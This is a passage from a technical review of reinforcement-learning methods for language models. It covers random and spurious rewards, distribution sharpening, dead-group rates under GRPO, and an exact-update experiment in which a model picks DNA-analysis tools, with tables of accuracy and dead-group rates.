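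Translation training has changed since both papers. Developers now start from large language models and often reward them using learned measures of quality, as *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes. The choice of data still matters. According to *Omnilingual MT* (2026), reinforcement learning on narrow, template-like instructions improved results on similar text but generalised poorly, while a more varied collection gave stable gains.

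In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) ran a test similar to the old constant-reward test, but on mathematics problems. They trained language models with rewards that had nothing to do with the correct answer. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Other model families often showed no such gains. Random rewards differ within a group, so GRPO's centring doesn't cancel them as it would a constant reward.

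Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, which they argue favours behaviour that was already likely. Chen and colleagues tested this on the same model by switching clipping off. Entropy then rose during training instead of falling, and accuracy often improved, whereas accuracy could decline with clipping on. The gain therefore did not require sharpening. The same model improved little with random rewards when it was trained on harder problems, so the effect depends on the model already being right much of the time.

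Other researchers have tried sharpening directly, without rewarding correct answers. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, trained one model to produce responses to which its original version assigned high probability, and another to produce correct ones. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the first model's best checkpoint scored 63.5% on MATH-500, close to the 66.8% achieved by rewarding correct answers. By the end of training, the first model's score had fallen to 19.6%, while the second model's was 66.9%. Short texts tend to have higher probabilities than long ones, so the first model's training favored short answers. When Mittal and colleagues removed this effect by fixing the response length, the final score was 60.0%.

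Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, sharpened a 4-billion-parameter model without training it, using a sampling method that favours responses with a high total probability. Sharpening raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On the harder AIME 2024 problems, accuracy was 10.0% with ordinary sampling, 9.6% with sharpening and 23.1% after reinforcement learning. The sampling method may explain part of the shortfall, because it nearly doubled the share of AIME responses that gave no final answer.

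Zhang and colleagues also had the original model write each response but substituted the trained model's first choice of token wherever it differed. This changed only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain on 120 AIME problems. Accuracy was 18.4% with the trained model's tokens, compared with 14.7% when they inserted the original model's first choice at such points, after the same opening word. Most of the benefit came from choosing different tokens, and less came from greater confidence in the old ones.

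Whether reinforcement learning merely sharpens a model also depends on how much the model has already learned from its training questions. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to saved versions of it. After supervised training on the same questions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 on school mathematics problems but lowered pass@32. Without the supervised training, it raised both. Kiegeland and Kreutzer drew the same distinction between familiar and new data, though results at 32 attempts can't rule out the loss that other studies found at hundreds of attempts.

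## A language model whose valid outputs can all be listed

The experiments on language models above mostly estimated probabilities from samples. In *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026), Liu, Ma and colleagues (not the *BroRL* team) chose a task with only 16 valid outputs. This let them train a 7-billion-parameter model with exact updates, as in a toy environment, and compare it with the same model trained by GRPO.

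### Sixteen ways to choose from four tools

The model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reads a multiple-choice question about DNA, such as which of four sequences comes from a virus, and chooses which of four analysis tools to run. A second language model, the reasoner, reads the tools' results and picks an answer. Training changes only the first model. The four tools have $2^4=16$ subsets, including the empty one, and the first model writes its choice as a short list such as "0,3". The prompt doesn't name the tools, so the model has to learn from rewards which ones help.

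Before training, Liu and colleagues ran the reasoner on all 16 subsets for each of 2,002 training questions and stored the results. A subset a with |a| tools earns

$$r(a)=\pm1+0.1\Big(1-\frac{|a|}{2}\Big)$$

with +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Each extra tool costs 0.05. The correct set is therefore known for every question, as in a toy, but smaller correct subsets earn slightly more than larger ones.

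### Exact updates on text

The 16 strings are between 5 and 13 tokens long, and longer strings tend to be less likely. If every token had a probability of 0.9, a 5-token string would have a probability of 0.59 and a 13-token string 0.25. The empty subset has the shortest string, so it would gain from its length alone. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues score each string $y_a$ by its average log-probability per token and apply a softmax to the 16 scores:

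$$s_a=\frac{1}{|y_a|}\sum_t\log p(y_{a,t}\mid y_{a,<t}),\qquad \pi(a)=\frac{e^{s_a}}{\sum_b e^{s_b}}$$

The expected reward is then a sum of 16 terms, $J=\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)$, and its gradient with respect to each score is $\pi(a)\,(r(a)-J)$, as given earlier for a tabular policy. Every subset enters every update, so dead groups cannot occur, though the gradient for an unlikely subset's score is still small. Unlike tabular logits, the 16 scores all depend on the same network parameters. Training also included an entropy bonus with a coefficient of 0.03.

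This objective doesn't cover invalid text. Lowering all 16 scores by the same amount leaves π unchanged, so the model could move probability from valid strings to invalid ones without penalty. In a check on 1,200 questions, though, nearly all its freely generated outputs were valid. GRPO samples whole responses, and 5% of its reward was for a valid format.

Averaging log-probabilities over tokens also makes π much flatter than the distribution the model samples from. During training, the top subset's probability reached 0.78, presumably measured on π. If the other 15 subsets shared the rest equally, their average log-probability per token would be about 4 lower than the top subset's. If the top subset and one of the others were each written in five tokens, the model would be about 400 million times more likely to generate the top one.

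### Dead groups by group size

Liu and colleagues also computed how often each trained model would produce each subset in ordinary generation. A group of N samples is dead when all its rewards are equal, which happens with probability $\sum_v w_v^N$, where $w_v$ is the total probability of the subsets that earn reward v. With two possible rewards, this is the formula given earlier. Bay and Yearick (2026) call it the silent-group rate in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The table gives averages over the test questions of three benchmarks.

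| Policy and benchmark | N = 2 | N = 4 | N = 6 | N = 8 | N = 16 | N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform choice, GenomeQA | 22.7% | 1.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Supervised, GenomeQA | 40.4% | 9.1% | 2.4% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GRPO, GenomeQA | 56.5% | 30.4% | 20.8% | 15.7% | 7.7% | 3.7% |
| GRPO, GenBench-X | 53.5% | 26.9% | 17.8% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 1.8% |
| GRPO, BM4 | 56.1% | 29.0% | 17.4% | 11.1% | 2.9% | 0.8% |
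| Exact updates, GenomeQA | 97.3% | 95.1% | 94.0% | 93.2% | 91.5% | 89.7% |

GRPO training used groups of six. The share of dead groups falls slowly as the group size N grows because the model puts most of its probability on one subset for some questions. For one question, a single subset had 98% of the probability, so at least 89% of groups of six would be dead, as would at least 52% of groups of 32.

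The rise from 0.2% to 20.8% emphasized in the paper is measured from the rate for uniform choice, not the model's rate before training. Both figures use the reward above, which can take ten values. GRPO training used a coarser reward, which depends on whether the tools changed the reasoner's answer from wrong to right or from right to wrong. On any one question, this reward separates only correct from incorrect subsets. Under it, the trained model's dead-group rate on GenomeQA was 79.6%. In the training logs, the rate rose from 66.9% to 80.0%, so most groups were already dead at the start of training.

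Many of those groups would be dead under any policy. On 37.7% of questions, all 16 subsets lead to the same outcome, right or wrong, so more varied samples would not help with the coarser reward.

In other training runs, the share of dead groups didn't always rise. *EP-GRPO* (2026) reports that, for groups of eight on mathematics problems, it rose from 53.6% early in training to 61.8% late. In *Selective Rollout* (2026), which covers household tasks in a text environment, it stayed near 40% over 60 rounds of training. The share also varied with difficulty. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports 68.2% for prompts labelled unlearnable and 21.3% for easy ones.

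### A fixed top choice with varied samples

The supervised model learned to imitate the best subset for each training question. The empty subset is its most likely choice for 92.8% of GenomeQA questions, yet only 2.4% of groups of six would be dead.

The empty subset comes first whenever it is more likely than any one of the other 15. The model gives it an average probability of 42.2%. If the others shared the rest equally, each would have 3.9%. The empty subset would then always come first, but six samples would all be empty only 0.6% of the time. The measured rate is higher because different subsets can earn the same reward and because the probabilities vary between questions.

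The preference for no tools comes from the reward. The empty subset is the best choice on 61.9% of the test questions. This includes 39.3% where the reasoner is right without tools, and 22.6% where no subset leads to the right answer, so the reward is highest when no tools are run. A model that can't distinguish these questions from the rest will reproduce the overall frequencies, and so will rank the empty subset first on almost every question.

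Exact training has a different effect, because it maximises expected reward. A correct answer earns 2 more reward than a wrong one, and using a tool subtracts 0.05, so a tool increases expected reward if it raises the chance of success by more than 2.5 percentage points. The exactly trained model put the empty subset first on only 0.2% of questions.

### Accuracy, cost and stability

The accuracies below are for the reasoner that supplied the training rewards. Liu and colleagues used the test answers to find the best fixed subset, so it is a reference point rather than a usable method.

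| Way of choosing tools | GenomeQA | GenBench-X | BM4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 45.3% | 54.2% | 48.0% |
| All four tools | 49.4% | 59.0% | 53.3% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 51.9% | 52.3% |
| Exact updates | 52.7% | 65.2% | 54.8% |
| Best fixed subset | 50.0% | 67.3% | 55.6% |

Exact training beat GRPO in all 15 combinations of three benchmarks and five reasoners, by 6.75 points on average. On GenomeQA it also used fewer tools per question (1.40 compared with 2.36).

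GRPO was a weak baseline, doing no better than random choice on GenomeQA and worse than random on GenBench-X. Much of the advantage of exact training seems to come from finding a good default, because the exactly trained model ran one tool, a classifier built on a DNA model, on 86% of GenomeQA questions and at least 96% of questions on the other benchmarks. On two benchmarks, always running a fixed subset of the tools beat the trained model.

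Dead groups plausibly explain why GRPO did not find this default, but the two methods also differed in their rewards, the entropy bonus and the number of updates. Exact training made about 500 updates on 16 questions each, while GRPO made 200 on 64 each. The difference in rewards probably explains only a small part of the gap, since exact training peaked at 51.2% on a 1,200-question test with the penalty for tool use and 49.2% without it.

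A more direct test varied how many subsets the exact method used at each visit to a question. Accuracy rose from 49.6% with 2 subsets to 50.5% with 4, 51.4% with 8 and 52.6% with all 16. Liu and colleagues conclude that covering more of the list helps. However, each increase is about one percentage point, and accuracy also differed by about that much when coverage was the same. It was 52.2% after training on 500 questions and 50.9% after training on 1,000.

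Two subsets per visit still gave 4 points more than GRPO's six samples. Liu and colleagues suggest that GRPO does worse because it samples from its own concentrated policy, while they drew their pairs uniformly. That may be right, but drawing uniformly also changes the update. They rescaled π within each pair, so two rare subsets drawn together could get a large update, while the full objective would barely change the probability of either.

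Exact training showed some instability. Accuracy peaked after the third pass through the data and fell from 52.6% to 51.3% after the fourth. With four subsets per visit, it fell from 50.5% to 45.2%. GRPO's accuracy levelled off after 75 of its 200 steps, although its training reward rose by another 21%. Four other GRPO configurations scored between 43.9% and 45.6%, so its settings don't explain its poor result.

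The claimed saving in reasoner calls depends on whether GRPO stores the result of each reward evaluation. Filling the reward table took 32,032 calls, while GRPO's schedule used 76,800 reward evaluations, 2.4 times as many. With stored results, GRPO would need at most 32,032 calls. In the experiment, both methods read from stored results.

### Concentration without sampling

The exactly trained model is the most concentrated in the dead-group table, so concentration in a language model doesn't require sampling noise. The exact equations predict this concentration, but the experiment doesn't isolate the drift between equally rewarded outputs, because smaller correct subsets receive more reward. Liu and colleagues don't report the distribution among correct outputs, though they could compute it from their stored data.

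The reported figures imply that the exactly trained model's pass@32 on GenomeQA is at most 63%. All 32 attempts get the same reward in 89.7% of groups, so extra attempts can turn failure into success in at most 10.3%. Choosing subsets uniformly at random would do better, with a pass@32 of at least 67%. At least one subset works for 77.4% of the questions, and on those questions 32 random draws would include a working subset at least 87% of the time.

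So exact training does better than random choice with one attempt and worse with 32. This is the same crossover as in the original puzzle, except that the baseline is random choice instead of the untrained model, whose distribution the paper doesn't give. As in the earlier example where two prompts shared three strategies, a default that works on many questions displaced the subsets that worked on the others.

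### Other models with a short list of outputs

GX-Chen and colleagues could also have computed exact probabilities in their test that rewarded only "1" and "2", but they counted generated answers instead. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* reports an experiment that computed the full distribution, in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct answered 64 multiple-choice questions with one of ten letters. The updates used samples and rewarded the most common letter in each group of samples, whether or not it was correct.

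The aim was to test a number derived for a tabular policy. A bonus for rare answers adds $-c\log(\text{share of the group})$ to each sample's reward. Near collapse, a group of N typically has N − 1 copies of the leading answer and one other. The leader earns $1+c\log\frac{N}{N-1}$ and the other answer earns $c\log N$, so the rare answer earns more when

$$c>\frac{1}{\log(N-1)}$$

For N = 8 the threshold is 0.514. If GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation before adding the bonus, the threshold is two to three times as high for a policy that hasn't yet collapsed. The researchers trained with group sizes from 8 to 64, with the bonus added before or after the division. All runs at 0.8 times the predicted threshold collapsed, and none did at about 1.2 times.

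The tabular theory was less accurate about which answer the model would settle on. It treats each question separately, so it predicts that the model will settle on whichever letter was most probable for that question at the start. The language model settled on the same letter for most questions, because the questions shared parameters.

### What a short list leaves out

In both experiments the model gives its answer without any reasoning first. If a model reasons before it answers, the probability of an answer a is a sum over every reasoning text c that could precede it:

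$$P(a)=\sum_c P(c)\,P(a\mid c)$$

There are far too many such texts to list, even with only ten possible answers. An exact update would have to divide credit among all the texts that lead to the same answer, and the 16-string experiment has almost no alternative ways to reach an answer. The closest example is the order in which tools are listed. "0,3" and "3,0" name the same tools, but Liu and colleagues score only one string per subset.

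The list also doubles with each added tool. Ten tools have 1,024 subsets, and a full reward table for the same questions would take about 2 million calls to the reasoner. Liu and colleagues tried five tools, with 32 subsets, and reached 45.4%, slightly above the 44.5% from running all five. They didn't train GRPO on the five-tool version. For larger sets, they suggest choosing a shortlist first, then applying exact updates to it.

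Testing the threshold for the rare-answer bonus doesn't require a list of valid outputs, because the bonus depends only on how often each final answer appears in a group. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* tests the threshold on 128 mathematics problems with written reasoning and groups of eight. The measured threshold lay between 0.45 and 0.6, consistent with the predicted 0.514. Compared with training without the bonus, training with it at 0.6 raised pass@32 from 56.1% to 71.0% but lowered pass@1 from 48.1% to 36.5%.
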